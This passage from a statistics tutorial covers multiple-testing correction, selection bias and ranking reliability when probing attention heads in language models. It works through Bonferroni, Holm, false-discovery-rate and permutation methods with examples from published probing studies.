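| 1,024 | 246 | 10% |
| 10,240 | 304 | 3% |
| 102,400 | 361 | 1% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of tests adds only about 60 statements. The number of statements depends largely on z², and making the significance level ten times stricter raises z² by only about 4, because the tail of the normal distribution shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−z²/2).

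The last column looks much worse because the data set is fixed. A researcher who plans for the correction before collecting data can still search a very large model, but one who already has 80 test statements may have almost no chance of finding a moderately informative head.

### Why more seeds are not a substitute for statements

Extra seeds cannot make up for the lost power if the test set stays the same. Redrawing the split helps at first, because different splits together test all 400 statements. With a standard deviation of 0.055 over 100 splits, a head needs a mean accuracy of about 61% to pass at the Bonferroni level. A head with a true accuracy of 65% passes about 90% of the time, if the Nadeau-Bengio correction is reliable at such strict levels.

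For a head with a true accuracy of 60%, the power is about 31% with 100 splits, and adding more seeds cannot raise it above about 40%. With 1,600 statements and 100 splits, the power would be over 99%.

With only 15 splits, however, the estimate of the standard deviation is itself uncertain. To allow for this, the t distribution's multiplier at the Bonferroni level is 5.4, compared with 4.1 for 100 splits. The mean accuracy a head needs to be significant is then 67%, up from 61% with 100 splits. So 15 splits are enough for an ordinary confidence interval, but 100 are better for a corrected t-test.

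### Estimating power by simulation

The formula above compares one probe with guessing. Many studies compare two probes instead, and the power then depends on how often both make the same mistakes. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to estimate this power in *On the data requirements of probing*. They drew many test sets of a given size from existing results, ran a significance test on each, and took the share of significant results as the power.

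They used McNemar's test, which looks only at the items on which the two probes disagree. If the first probe alone is right on b items and the second alone is right on c, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c)

A test set of 256 sentences was enough to distinguish BERT from a copy damaged by training on scrambled text. Their accuracies differed by roughly 9 to 15 percentage points. On a verb tense task, BERT and GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, usually differed by 3 to 5 points. Distinguishing them took more than 1,024 sentences, but 4,096 were enough. On a word order task, even 16,384 sentences were not enough to distinguish logistic regression from a small MLP.

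The paper also recommends training set sizes, based on a theoretical bound on how far a classifier's accuracy can fall short of the best possible. These recommendations were much less useful. For the damaged copy of BERT, they ranged from 17,000 to 50,000 sentences, although 1,024 had been enough.

A researcher can use the same kind of simulation for attention heads by setting the significance level to 0.05/1,024. The pilot results should not come from a head chosen for its high score, because that score is probably an overestimate and would inflate the estimated power.

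### Ten p-values

To compare the less strict corrections, suppose a researcher tests ten heads and sorts their p-values from lowest to highest. The other columns show the threshold each method uses for each p-value.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.0012 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 | 0.0034 |
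| 3 | 0.0058 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.0120 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.0260 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.0290 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.0480 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.0350 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.2100 | 0.0050 | 0.0167 | 0.0400 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.4700 | 0.0050 | 0.0250 | 0.0450 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.7800 | 0.0050 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0171 |
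| Heads that pass | 7 without correction | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

### Holm's method

Holm's method starts at the top of the list and compares the lowest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its level, and only the heads before that point pass. Here the third head passes because 0.0058 is below 0.05/8, and the fourth fails because 0.0120 is above 0.05/7.

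The method controls the family-wise error rate in the strong sense, under any dependence between the tests. Suppose that m₀ of the heads are uninformative and at least one of them passes. At most m − m₀ heads, all informative, passed before the first uninformative one, so it was tested at a level of at most α/m₀. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the m₀ uninformative heads to have a p-value of α/m₀ or less. By the union bound, the probability of this is at most α.

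Every head that passes with Bonferroni correction also passes with Holm's method, so there is no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni. In a large model, though, Holm's method adds very little power. If 30 of 1,024 heads have passed, the next head is tested at a level of 0.05/994, which is almost the same as 0.05/1,024. Even after half of the heads have passed, the number of correct answers needed on 80 statements falls only from 58 to 57.

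*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (Singh, Le and colleagues, 2026) used Holm's method when testing whether language models reason without showing it. The study measured whether a model's behaviour on a plain question was closer to its behaviour when told to reason step by step or when told to answer directly. Two versions of a small model, four sets of questions and two software set-ups gave 16 results. Seven were significant without correction and six with it. The result that lost significance had a p-value of 0.046, which Holm's method raised to 0.46.

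The other six p-values were all about 0.001 or lower, so Bonferroni correction would have kept the same six results.

The result that lost significance after correction came from a negative control, a test on simple arithmetic that should not require hidden reasoning. Correction makes an unwanted effect in a negative control harder to detect, so a study can appear to pass this check because it has too little power. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a non-significant result in the control does not show that the effect is zero.

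### The maximum-statistic permutation test

Holm's method and Bonferroni correction both allow for the worst possible dependence between heads. A permutation test can measure the actual dependence instead. For the 1,024-head example, it works as follows:

1. Shuffle the labels once, and use the same shuffled labels for every head.
2. Retrain the probes for all 1,024 heads on the usual splits.
3. Record only the highest mean accuracy among them.
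4. Repeat this B times.

The corrected p-value for a head is (1 + b)/(B + 1), where B is the number of shuffles and b is the number of shuffles in which the highest accuracy among all heads was at least as high as this head's real accuracy. It estimates how often the best of all the heads would do at least this well by chance.

The result depends on how the heads' scores vary together, so it cannot be calculated from the ten p-values alone. Suppose that in 39 of 999 shuffles, the highest of the ten heads' scores is at least as high as the third head's actual score. The third head's corrected p-value is then 40/1,000, or 0.040, and it passes. With Bonferroni correction, its p-value would be 0.058. If the highest score is at least as high as the fourth head's actual score in 79 shuffles, the fourth head's corrected p-value is 0.080, and it fails.

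The gain in power depends on how correlated the heads are. Independent heads would give almost no gain. If all 32 heads in each layer were copies of each other, the test would in effect cover 32 heads, one per layer, and the power for a head with a true accuracy of 65% on 80 statements would rise from 10% to about 39%. Real heads should fall in between.

*Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* tested a version of the permutation method that records the lowest p-value in each shuffle instead of the highest score. The simulated data had no real effect, but without correction, at least one of 48 variants of an analysis was significant in about 70% of data sets with 100 observations and in 76% of those with 3,000. With 48 independent tests, the rate would have been 91%. The permutation method kept the rate at 5% for every sample size, while Bonferroni correction pushed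 it lower than necessary.

Using p-values is also safer when some heads have noisier scores than others. With raw accuracies, the noisiest heads would produce most of the highest scores and make the threshold too strict for the rest.

The test controls the family-wise error rate however the heads' scores depend on one another, as long as the shuffling is valid for the data, which includes keeping groups of statements intact. It gives strong control if the labels are unrelated to the outputs of all the uninformative heads taken together. The highest score among those heads is then as likely to be high with real labels as with shuffled ones, and including the informative heads in the shuffles can only make the threshold stricter.

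It needs far fewer shuffles than a separate permutation test for each head. Its p-values are already corrected, so 999 shuffles are enough to reach 0.001. With 15 splits per shuffle, that takes about 15 million probes. This is close to the 12 million for Bonferroni correction when the researcher stops testing heads that have already failed, so computing time gives little reason to choose one over the other.

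### Controlling the false discovery rate

The other option is to accept some false positives. If R heads pass and V of them are uninformative, the false discovery rate is the average of V/R over many repetitions of the study, with V/R counted as zero when no head passes. At a rate of 5%, a list of 100 heads may contain about five false positives, whereas methods that control the family-wise error rate limit the chance of even one.

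The Benjamini-Hochberg method compares the k-th lowest p-value with a level of 0.05 × k/m. It finds the highest p-value that is at or below its level, and that head and every head with a lower p-value pass. In the table, the sixth p-value is the highest that meets its level (0.0290 against 0.0300). The fifth head therefore passes too, even though its p-value of 0.0260 is above its level of 0.0250.

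The method controls the false discovery rate if the tests are independent, and also under certain forms of positive dependence, in which uninformative heads tend to score high or low together. Such dependence is plausible for probes that classify the same statements, but it isn't guaranteed. The Benjamini-Yekutieli method works under any dependence. It divides each level by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is 2.9 for ten heads and 7.5 for 1,024.

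The gain from Benjamini-Hochberg grows with the number of informative heads, because each head that passes relaxes the significance level for the others. The table gives the approximate power in the 1,024-head example, assuming that every informative head has a true accuracy of 65% and the researcher uses one split with 80 test statements.

| Method | Power with 50 informative heads | Power with 200 informative heads |
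|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 10% | 10% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 28% | 55% |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | 6% | 21% |

With 200 informative heads, Benjamini-Hochberg would select about 114 heads, including about four false positives. Benjamini-Yekutieli is stricter than Bonferroni correction unless at least eight heads pass, so it is a poor choice when a researcher expects only a few informative heads.

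Singh and colleagues repeated their analysis with all 63 possible subsets of their six measurements to check that their result did not depend on how they combined them. On their main set of questions, between 84.1% and 90.5% of the subsets gave a significant positive result without correction, depending on the model and software. Holm's method reduced this to between 65.1% and 84.1%, while Benjamini-Hochberg left the range unchanged because its significance thresholds are close to 0.05 when most tests pass.

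The guarantee holds on average across studies, and correlation between heads can make individual studies much worse than that average. If many uninformative heads score high together, most studies will have few false positives and an occasional study will have many. The guarantee also applies only to the full list. If a researcher selects the ten most interesting heads from a list of 114, the share of false positives among those ten could exceed 5%.

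The share of false discoveries also depends on whether the researcher counts tests or heads. In its larger model, *Start Making Sense(s)* tested 384 heads at 20 training checkpoints, for a total of 7,680 tests. Suppose that 100 tests pass, of which 95 are real discoveries from five heads that pass at 19 checkpoints each, and five are false discoveries from five other heads. Then 5% of the passing tests are false discoveries, but half of the ten heads on the list are there by mistake. A head that passes at many checkpoints is more convincing than one that passes at only one, although results from neighbouring checkpoints are not independent.

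### Effect-size thresholds

When most heads pass even after correction, a researcher can also require a minimum effect size. Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026) did this with a video generation model in *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*. Throughout training, they scored from 0 to 1 how strongly each head concentrated its attention on a few frames. For each of 588 heads, they tested whether the trend in this score changed direction or speed.

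| Rule | Heads kept in run A | Heads kept in run B |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 369 | 496 |
| Score rises by more than 0.1 | 153 | 44 |
| Both | 75 | 26 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli, and score rises by more than 0.1 | 33 | 20 |

With 369 and 496 heads passing, the Benjamini-Hochberg significance thresholds were about 0.031 and 0.042, hardly stricter than no correction. Most of the reduction in the number of heads came from requiring a minimum rise.

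Ha and colleagues do not claim a false discovery rate of 5%. Their p-values come from simulated trends that do not match the uneven spacing of the checkpoints, and their checks suggest that the test passes too many heads. Selecting the heads with a large rise also changes the list the guarantee would cover. They therefore treat the test as a screening step and rely more on whether the results recur in other training runs. Every run had selected heads in the first layer, but the heads differed between runs.

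A minimum effect does not become easier to reach as the data set grows. Ha and colleagues fixed theirs before analysing the two runs in the table, so they could not choose a value that gave an attractive number of heads. But a fixed cutoff can still give unstable results. Ha and colleagues attribute much of the gap between 75 and 26 heads to the many heads with a rise close to 0.1.

A researcher can build the minimum into the null hypothesis, for example by testing whether the true accuracy is at most 60% instead of 50%. This accounts for the uncertainty in the score, unlike a rule that discards heads with an observed accuracy below 60%. The test also requires much more data. With 80 test statements and Bonferroni correction over 1,024 heads, a head would need 65 correct answers instead of 58.

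### Should researchers correct at all?

Some scientists reject corrections altogether. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman (1990) made the best-known case in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*. Like Rubin, he pointed out that each test has the same error rate however many others a researcher runs. Correction lowers that rate only by missing more real effects. In his view, correction also assumes that chance is the first explanation for whatever scientists observe. He argued that this contradicts the basic premise of empirical research, that nature follows regular laws, and that scientists should be willing to explore leads that may turn out to be wrong.

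Part of this argument applies well to attention heads, because it may be rare for a head to carry no information about a label. Even probes on networks with random weights can beat guessing. Rejecting the null hypothesis of 50% accuracy would then seldom be an error, but it would not be very interesting either. The argument is weaker when the null hypothesis is a harder baseline, such as the accuracy of a probe that sees only the length of a statement, because many heads may fail to beat it.

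Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, objected that the correction concerns the hypothesis that all the null hypotheses are true, which researchers rarely care about. In his analogy, a doctor orders 20 laboratory tests and learns only that some are abnormal. Frane (2019), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, replied that this describes a single test of all the hypotheses together. Frane is right, because Bonferroni correction gives strong control, which lets researchers draw a conclusion about each hypothesis.

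Perneger mainly objected that Bonferroni correction makes the interpretation of a finding depend on how many other tests the researcher ran. A head with a p-value of 0.0001 would be significant in a model with 144 heads, but not in one with 1,024. Like Rubin's argument, this objection holds for a head named in advance but not for one found in a search, because a larger search is more likely to produce such a low p-value by chance. Among 1,024 uninformative heads, an average of 0.1 would have a p-value that low, compared with 0.014 among 144.

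Perneger recommended describing which tests a study ran and why. Savitz and Olshan (1998), in *Describing Data Requires No Adjustment for Multiple Comparisons*, questioned the need for tests and said researchers should use them "infrequently". For probes, this would mean reporting every head's accuracy and confidence interval without declaring any significant. That works well as long as nobody then picks out the highest scores.

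Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues (2026), in *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing*, propose a rule based on this kind of selection. Under it, researchers should correct if, and only if, they emphasize some results more because those results have low p-values. The family then consists of all the tests that were candidates for that emphasis. Of the 18 articles on the question in the paper's table, five oppose correction, two support it, and 11 recommend it only in certain cases.

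They use the rule to answer the argument, which Rubin also makes, that a claim about one hypothesis needs no correction. Suppose a drug company tests three doses, finds a significant effect for only one, and proposes to market that one. The company should correct for all three tests because it recommends that dose on the basis of its p-value, even if it says that it tested three separate hypotheses and drew three separate conclusions.

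The rule can also make the family smaller. For a study of 23,081 RNA markers and 825 microRNA markers for cancer survival, Hoffmann and colleagues would correct across both groups together if the researchers planned to highlight whichever group looked stronger. If they planned to report both equally, they could correct within each group separately. One microRNA marker was significant only with the separate correction.

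In studies of attention heads, the rule usually requires correcting over every head, because naming the best ones gives them more emphasis. A heat map of all 1,024 accuracies would not need correction. Readers can still pick out the brightest cells, so Hoffmann and colleagues suggest reporting both corrected and uncorrected p-values. They also admit that "emphasis" is open to interpretation, and that researchers can convince themselves they had intended to focus on a result all along.

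### Matching the error rate to the purpose

The right error rate depends on what the researcher will do with the heads that pass.

| Purpose | Error rate to control | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Test a head that an earlier study named | Type I error rate of one test | No correction |
| Name the heads that carry the information | Family-wise error rate | Maximum-statistic test, or Holm |
| Choose candidates for further experiments | False discovery rate | Benjamini-Hochberg |
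| Describe how accuracy varies across the model | None | Intervals for all heads |

If a paper reports that head 7 of layer 12 tracks truth, other researchers may build on that claim, and a mistake can waste a lot of their work. Among the methods that control the family-wise error rate, the maximum-statistic test usually has the most power when heads are correlated. Holm's method is simpler and works with p-values from any valid test.

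In a search for candidates, a false positive wastes one experiment, but a missed head may never be examined again. *Start Making Sense(s)* ran follow-up experiments on its candidates. In the model with 14 million parameters, two heads attended strongly to the word that resolves an ambiguity, such as "marinated" in "marinated lamb". When the researchers inserted a short phrase between that word and the ambiguous one, one of the heads attended mainly to the last word of the phrase instead. It had apparently been tracking position more than meaning, which no correction for multiple tests could have revealed. Any follow-up probing should use statements that were not used in the search.

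Corrections do little to support a negative conclusion. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) copied the outputs of selected heads from one prompt into another, such as from an addition problem into a subtraction problem, and found no clean transfer of the requested computation. He used Benjamini-Hochberg for later experiments, but notes that the earlier results for attention heads lack full confidence intervals and correction. The missing intervals matter more than the missing correction, which could only have reduced the number of positive results. Intervals would show how large an effect could have gone undetected. Similarly, a researcher who finds no informative heads among 1,024 should report the power of the search. With 80 test statements and Bonferroni correction, the search would miss a head with a true accuracy of 65% nine times out of ten.

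## Accuracy of the heads and seeds chosen as best

A paper that probes 1,024 heads will usually highlight the accuracy of the best one. On average that number is too high, because a head can rank first through chance on the test statements as well as by carrying more information than the others. Statisticians call this error "selection bias". Choosing the best of 100 seeds can have the same effect.

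### How large the bias can be

Suppose that none of the 1,024 heads carries any information, and that their results on 80 test statements are independent. Each head's accuracy then has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 5.6 points. The highest of 1,024 independent normal values is on average about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best head should score about

0.5 + 3.25 × 0.056 = 0.68

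The exact binomial calculation also gives 0.68. The same head would average 50% on 80 new statements, so the bias is 18 points.

Averaging over 100 splits lowers the standard deviation of a head's mean accuracy to about 2.8 points, and the best uninformative head then scores about 59%.

Correlation between heads also reduces the bias. If every pair of heads has a correlation of r, the best score is on average √(1 − r) times as far above 50% as it would be with independent heads. With r = 0.5, the average best score on a single split is 63% instead of 68%. The best score also varies more from study to study, because chance tends to raise or lower all the heads' scores together.

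The reported accuracy is still biased after the p-value is corrected. For example, a head with a true accuracy of 65% passes with Bonferroni correction only if it gets at least 58 of the 80 statements right, or 72.5%. Its average reported accuracy over the studies in which it passes is 74%. Without correction, the threshold is 48 correct answers and the average is 66%. So the stricter the test, the more the reported accuracy overstates the true accuracy of the informative heads that pass. Anyone who repeats such a study should expect a lower accuracy, even if the head is informative.

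### Informative, best, or in the top ten

The tests in the previous sections support the claim that a certain head is informative, but not that it is the best head in the model or that ten particular heads are the top ten.

Suppose head A gets 64 of the 80 statements right and head B gets 60. Both pass the Bonferroni threshold of 58. They disagree on 16 statements, and A is right on ten of these and B on six. McNemar's test gives χ² = (10 − 6)²/16 = 1 and a p-value of 0.32, so there is little evidence that A is better than B.

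To claim that head A is the best, the researcher has to show that it beats each of the other 1,023 heads. For each comparison, a significance level of 0.05/1,023 is safe, because the claim can be wrong only if some head significantly beat the true best head, and only 1,023 heads could do that. This standard is very hard to meet with 80 statements. Even if A is right on every statement where it and another head disagree, there must be at least 15 such statements, so A needs a lead of at least 15 correct answers over every other head. By the same argument, a claim about the top ten heads involves 10 × 1,014 = 10,140 comparisons.

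Much larger test sets can also fail to separate neighbours in a ranking. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined a public ranking of 395 language models based on 28,659 test questions. For each of the 394 pairs of adjacent models, they tested the claim that the higher-ranked model was better. Only three of these claims were statistically significant, even without correction.

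A researcher can express this uncertainty as a range of ranks. With the simultaneous intervals from the section on Bonferroni correction, one head is clearly better than another only if their intervals do not overlap. For the head with a mean accuracy of 80% over 100 splits, the simultaneous interval starts at 70.3%. Any other head with a mean above roughly 58% could be better, because its interval reaches 70.3%. If there are 60 other heads like this, the researcher can report that the head with 80% accuracy is in the top 61.

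### How many examples a ranking needs

Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, give a formula for how much data is needed to rank heads reliably. They looked for heads that help a language model sort documents by relevance to a query. A head scored well on an example if it paid more attention to the relevant document than to 49 similar but irrelevant ones. They averaged each head's score over 1,000 examples and kept the top eight heads.

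The formula works for any score between 0 and 1, including a probe's accuracy, where each test statement counts as 1 if the probe is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let μ be a head's true mean score and μ̂ its observed mean over N independent examples. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the two are far apart:

P(|μ̂ − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²)

Let Δ be the gap in true score between the worst head in the true top set and the best head outside it. If every observed mean is within Δ/2 of its true value, then each head in the top set still scores higher than each head outside it, and the observed top set is correct. Setting ε = Δ/2 and adding up the probabilities for all H heads with the union bound gives

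P(wrong top set) ≤ 2H exp(−NΔ²/2)

For this to be at most 5%, the researcher needs

N ≥ (2/Δ²) × ln(2H/0.05)

With 1,024 heads and a gap of 5 points, this is 800 × ln(40,960), or about 8,500 examples.

| Gap between the top set and the rest | Examples that guarantee the right set with 95% probability |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 530 |
| 10 points | 2,100 |
| 5 points | 8,500 |
| 2 points | 53,000 |

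For probes, these are test statements, and training statements are additional. The number required depends far more on the size of the gap than on the number of heads, since ten times as many heads would raise it only from 8,500 to about 10,300. With 80 test statements, the gap would have to be 52 points under the formula, which is more than the difference between guessing and a perfect score.

These numbers are conservative, partly because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance. Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that intervals based on it depend only on the sample size and the range of the scores, not on how much the scores vary. In his experiments, which altered the internal states of neural networks, intervals that adapt to the variance supported the same conclusions with 10 to 30 times less data. Probes would usually gain less, because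 at an accuracy of 75%, for example, the variance is three quarters of its maximum.

The formula also requires an accurate estimate for every head, including those with no chance of reaching the top set, and it assumes the worst possible dependence between errors. Suppose ten heads have a true accuracy of 75%, the other 1,014 have 70%, and their errors are independent. About 2,800 test statements would then be enough to identify the best ten with 95% probability. If heads tend to make mistakes on the same statements, even fewer may be enough, because a statement's difficulty affects both heads in a comparison and largely cancels out.

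Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Tran and colleagues studied, has 1,024 heads. With 1,000 examples, the formula guarantees its top eight only if the gap between the eighth and ninth heads is at least 0.146. Tran and colleagues report that repeated evaluations nevertheless gave highly overlapping sets of heads.

A stable ranking of heads is useful only if the score measures the right thing. Tran and colleagues compared eight heads chosen by their contrastive score with eight chosen only for their attention to the relevant document. On a test of finding duplicate questions with the language model Mistral, the contrastive heads scored 85.2 out of 100, all heads together scored 81.1, and the heads chosen by attention alone scored 71.5. More examples would not have fixed the ranking by attention alone, because a head that attends strongly to the right document may attend just as strongly to the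 wrong ones.

### When the ranking matters little

Sometimes many heads hold similar information, and ranking them exactly is not worth much effort. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) trained probes on all 960 heads of DeepSeek-7B-Chat to predict the gap between the probability the model gave an answer and the ideal probability, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer. The best head explained only 8.5% of the variance (R² of 0.085), and the average head explained 2.2%. Miao and colleagues then ranked the heads and added up their R² values. The top 48 heads accounted for 15.8% of the total, and it took 526 heads to reach 80%.

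If all 960 heads were equally good, 48 of them would hold 5% of the total, so the ranking did find better heads, but not a small group that holds most of the signal. The sum is a rough measure because it counts information twice when two heads share it, so a few heads might contain most of what can be learned from all 960. It also includes only positive values, so some of the lower-ranked heads' share may be noise.

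The result matters for steering. Miao and colleagues used the method of Li and colleagues to steer selected heads while the model answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Steering lowered accuracy from 50.8% to 48.9%. Adjusting the answer probabilities with a probe on the residual stream, which combines the outputs of all heads, raised accuracy to 54.0%.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, tested more directly how much the ranking of heads matters. They choose one head in each layer and average the probes' outputs over all layers to predict whether a statement is true, or whether a model is about to give a false answer. On three models and three data sets, they replaced the top-ranked head in each layer with a random one 50 times, and AUROC fell by only 0.3 to 0.7 points on average. Using the lowest-ranked head in every layer lowered AUROC by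 at most 3.7 points, and averaging the top five heads instead of using only the best changed it by at most 0.1 points.

Ranking the heads added very little to a detector that combines many layers, mainly because heads in the same layer gave similar predictions, with an average correlation between 0.65 and 0.75. Averaging over about 30 layers also evens out the weaknesses of individual heads, so a random head may still be worse than the best one when used alone. A paper that claims its top heads are special should therefore compare them with random heads from the same layers, as Kadir and Sonntag did for heads that attend to images.

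### Choosing and measuring on different data

The simplest remedy is to choose heads on one part of the data and measure their accuracy on another. In the 1,024-head example, the researcher could rank all heads by their cross-validated accuracy on the 320 training statements, keep the best ten, retrain their probes on all 320 and test only those ten on the other 80. The choice does not depend on the test statements, so it does not bias any of the ten test accuracies.

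The researcher also has to correct for only ten tests. At a level of 0.05/10, a head needs 52 correct answers instead of 58, and a head with a true accuracy of 65% passes about 55% of the time instead of 10%. Such a head would almost always be among the ten chosen, unless many others were as good. Choosing on 240 statements and testing on 160 would raise the power to about 90%, if the probes learn as well from the smaller training set. This is about as powerful as the corrected t-test over 100 splits, and the reported accuracies are unbiased.

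The bias returns if the researcher then picks the best of the ten heads on the new statements. If all ten have a true accuracy of 65%, the highest of ten independent scores on 80 statements will average about 73%. The researcher should report all ten scores, or choose one head before looking at the test results.

Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, used several separate sets of prompts to choose heads for a benchmark. The prompts tested whether the language model Qwen2.5-7B could recall a value from earlier in the text. After "A red, B blue, C green", for example, a later "B" should lead to "blue". The search had four steps:

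1. Rank all 784 heads by how much more attention they paid to the right value than to the wrong ones.
2. On separate prompts, remove each of the top 32 heads in turn by replacing its output with an average, and measure how much this weakened the model's preference for the right value.
3. Select eight heads by the lower end of a bootstrap interval for this effect, with at most two heads per layer.
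4. On 256 new prompts, compare the effect of the eight heads with that of eight control heads from the same layers.

The selected heads had a much larger effect than the controls, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. The last step was a single planned comparison, so it did not need a correction for the 784 heads in the first step.

Using the lower end of an interval in the third step is also sensible, because it favours heads with a reliably large effect over heads whose estimates are high but noisy.

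The final test shows that the eight heads matter as a group, but not that each one matters or that they are the best eight. A head that ranked 33rd for attention could not be chosen, and neither could a third strong head in the same layer. This is good enough for building a benchmark, since Erramilli needed heads with a real effect rather than a complete list.

### Nested cross-validation

With only 400 statements, setting some aside for confirmation leaves fewer for choosing a head and training its probe. Nested cross-validation uses every statement both to choose a head and to test the choice, but never in the same round. The researcher divides the statements into five parts and holds out one. Using only the other four, they rank all the heads by inner cross-validation, choose the best and train its probe. They then test that probe on the held-out part, and repeat the process with each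 of the other parts held out in turn. With five inner folds, this takes 5 × 5 × 1,024 = 25,600 probes for the ranking and five more for the final tests.

If all the heads are uninformative, this method's average result is about 50%, whereas the best mean accuracy from ordinary repeated splits is about 59%. Bates and colleagues proposed a method with the same name, but they used the inner rounds to estimate a variance rather than to choose a head.

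The result is the accuracy of the procedure of picking the best head and training a probe on it, not the accuracy of any particular head, because the head picked may differ between the five rounds. The researcher should report which head was picked in each round, since frequent changes are a sign that the ranking is unreliable.

Guo and colleagues chose their heads within the training part of each of five folds. For comparison, they also selected the single best layer in each fold. They selected the same layer in all five folds for only four of the 18 combinations of model and data set, and a different layer in every fold for one. Averaging over layers can work better than selecting one when the selection is this unstable. On the held-out data, the average over all layers beat the selected layer in all 18 combinations, by 0.55 to 5.15 points of AUROC.

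### Intervals that remain valid after selection

If there are no separate data for confirmation, the researcher can report the simultaneous intervals described earlier. Those intervals are wide, though. Yang and Chen suggest a joint method called max-t when the scores of all the candidates are available. One way to apply it to heads is with a bootstrap:

1. Keep the trained probes fixed and resample the test statements with replacement.
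2. For each head, compute how far its accuracy has moved, in standard errors.
3. Record the largest movement among all 1,024 heads.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values.

This percentile replaces the Bonferroni multiplier of 4.06. If the heads tend to move together, it will be smaller and the intervals narrower.

The resampling has to match the way the researcher computed the ranking. Yang and Chen studied five differently trained versions of a small model. The versions had a median correlation of about 0.90 across all test questions pooled. But the ranking used the average of two benchmark scores, and those averages had a correlation of only 0.46. The smaller benchmark had less than a tenth of the questions but accounted for about 91% of the variance in the average. When they resampled whole school subjects in the larger benchmark instead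 of single questions, the correlation rose to 0.92. A researcher who ranks heads by their average over several data sets should therefore resample within each data set, and resample related statements as a group.

A confidence interval can also account for the selection directly. Suppose the paper reports only heads with at least 58 of 80 correct. A conditional interval contains the true accuracies for which the observed score would not be surprising among heads that reached 58. For a head with 64 correct, it runs from about 65% to 88%, whereas the Clopper-Pearson interval starts at 70%.

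The difference is much larger for a head that only just passed. With 60 correct, the ordinary 95% Wilson interval is 64.5% to 83.2%. But about 12% of uninformative heads that pass the threshold of 58 score 60 or more, so the conditional interval includes 50%. The head still passes the corrected test, because uninformative heads very rarely reach 58. Once the researcher allows for the selection, however, they can learn little from the score about the head's true accuracy.

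Researchers can also bias the selection of a head by adding test statements until it looks good, and an ordinary interval is then invalid. Asiaee recommends confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid no matter how often the researcher checks. A simple version divides the permitted error of 5% among all possible sample sizes, with most of it going to the smallest ones. With 400 statements, its half-width is 14.2 points, compared with 6.8 points for a Hoeffding interval with a fixed sample size, so it is better to choose the sample size beforehand if possible.

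### Choosing the best of 100 seeds

Picking the best seed by its test accuracy causes the same bias as picking the best head. In the 1,024-head example, an uninformative head with a mean accuracy of 50% scores about 64% on the best of its 100 splits. The highest of all 102,400 accuracies would be about 74%. Choosing a seed also has no practical value here, because the best seed is mainly one that produced an easy set of test statements.

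Choosing a seed makes more sense when the data stay fixed and the seed changes the probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes read the activations of one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash rather than individual heads, and most are small neural networks.

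For each probe design, Kramár and colleagues trained 100 seeds, kept the one with the lowest loss on validation data, and reported its loss on separate test data. The loss is a weighted average of false alarms and missed attacks. Because the test data was not used to choose the seed, the choice does not bias the reported loss.

Choosing among seeds reduced test loss only slightly. Compared with the seed that had the median validation loss, the chosen seed reduced test loss by 0.008 on average over ten designs, but the median reduction was only 0.003. Two designs, with reductions of 0.023 and 0.031, account for most of the average, and for another design the chosen seed was 0.003 worse. The choice of design mattered more. Among the median seeds, the best design had a test loss of 0.027, compared with 0.064 for a simple linear probe.

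The paper also lists the lowest test loss among the 100 seeds of each design. On average, this was 0.021 below the median seed's test loss, nearly three times the gain from choosing seeds on validation data. Someone who chose seeds on the test data would have reported this larger gain. Part of it may be real, since the test prompts were deliberately different from the validation prompts and some seeds may work better on them. Measuring how much of the gain is luck would require a third set of data.

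#### The smoothed bootstrap

Kramár and colleagues wanted to know how much the result would change if they trained 100 new seeds and again kept the best. An ordinary bootstrap would draw 100 seeds with replacement from the existing ones. But the seed with the lowest validation loss appears in 63% of such samples and would be chosen in all of them. One of the three seeds with the lowest validation losses would be chosen in about 95% of samples, so the interval would depend on just a few test losses.

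They smoothed the data to avoid this:

1. Record the validation loss v and the test loss t of every seed, leaving out seeds whose training failed.
2. Convert each test loss to ln(t/(1 − t)), so that no simulated loss can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.
3. Fit a smooth two-dimensional distribution to the pairs by placing a small bell-shaped curve on each one. This is a kernel density estimate.
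4. Draw as many artificial seeds from this distribution as there are real ones.
5. Select the artificial seed with the lowest validation loss, convert its test loss back and record it.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 a total of 20,000 times, and use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the interval.

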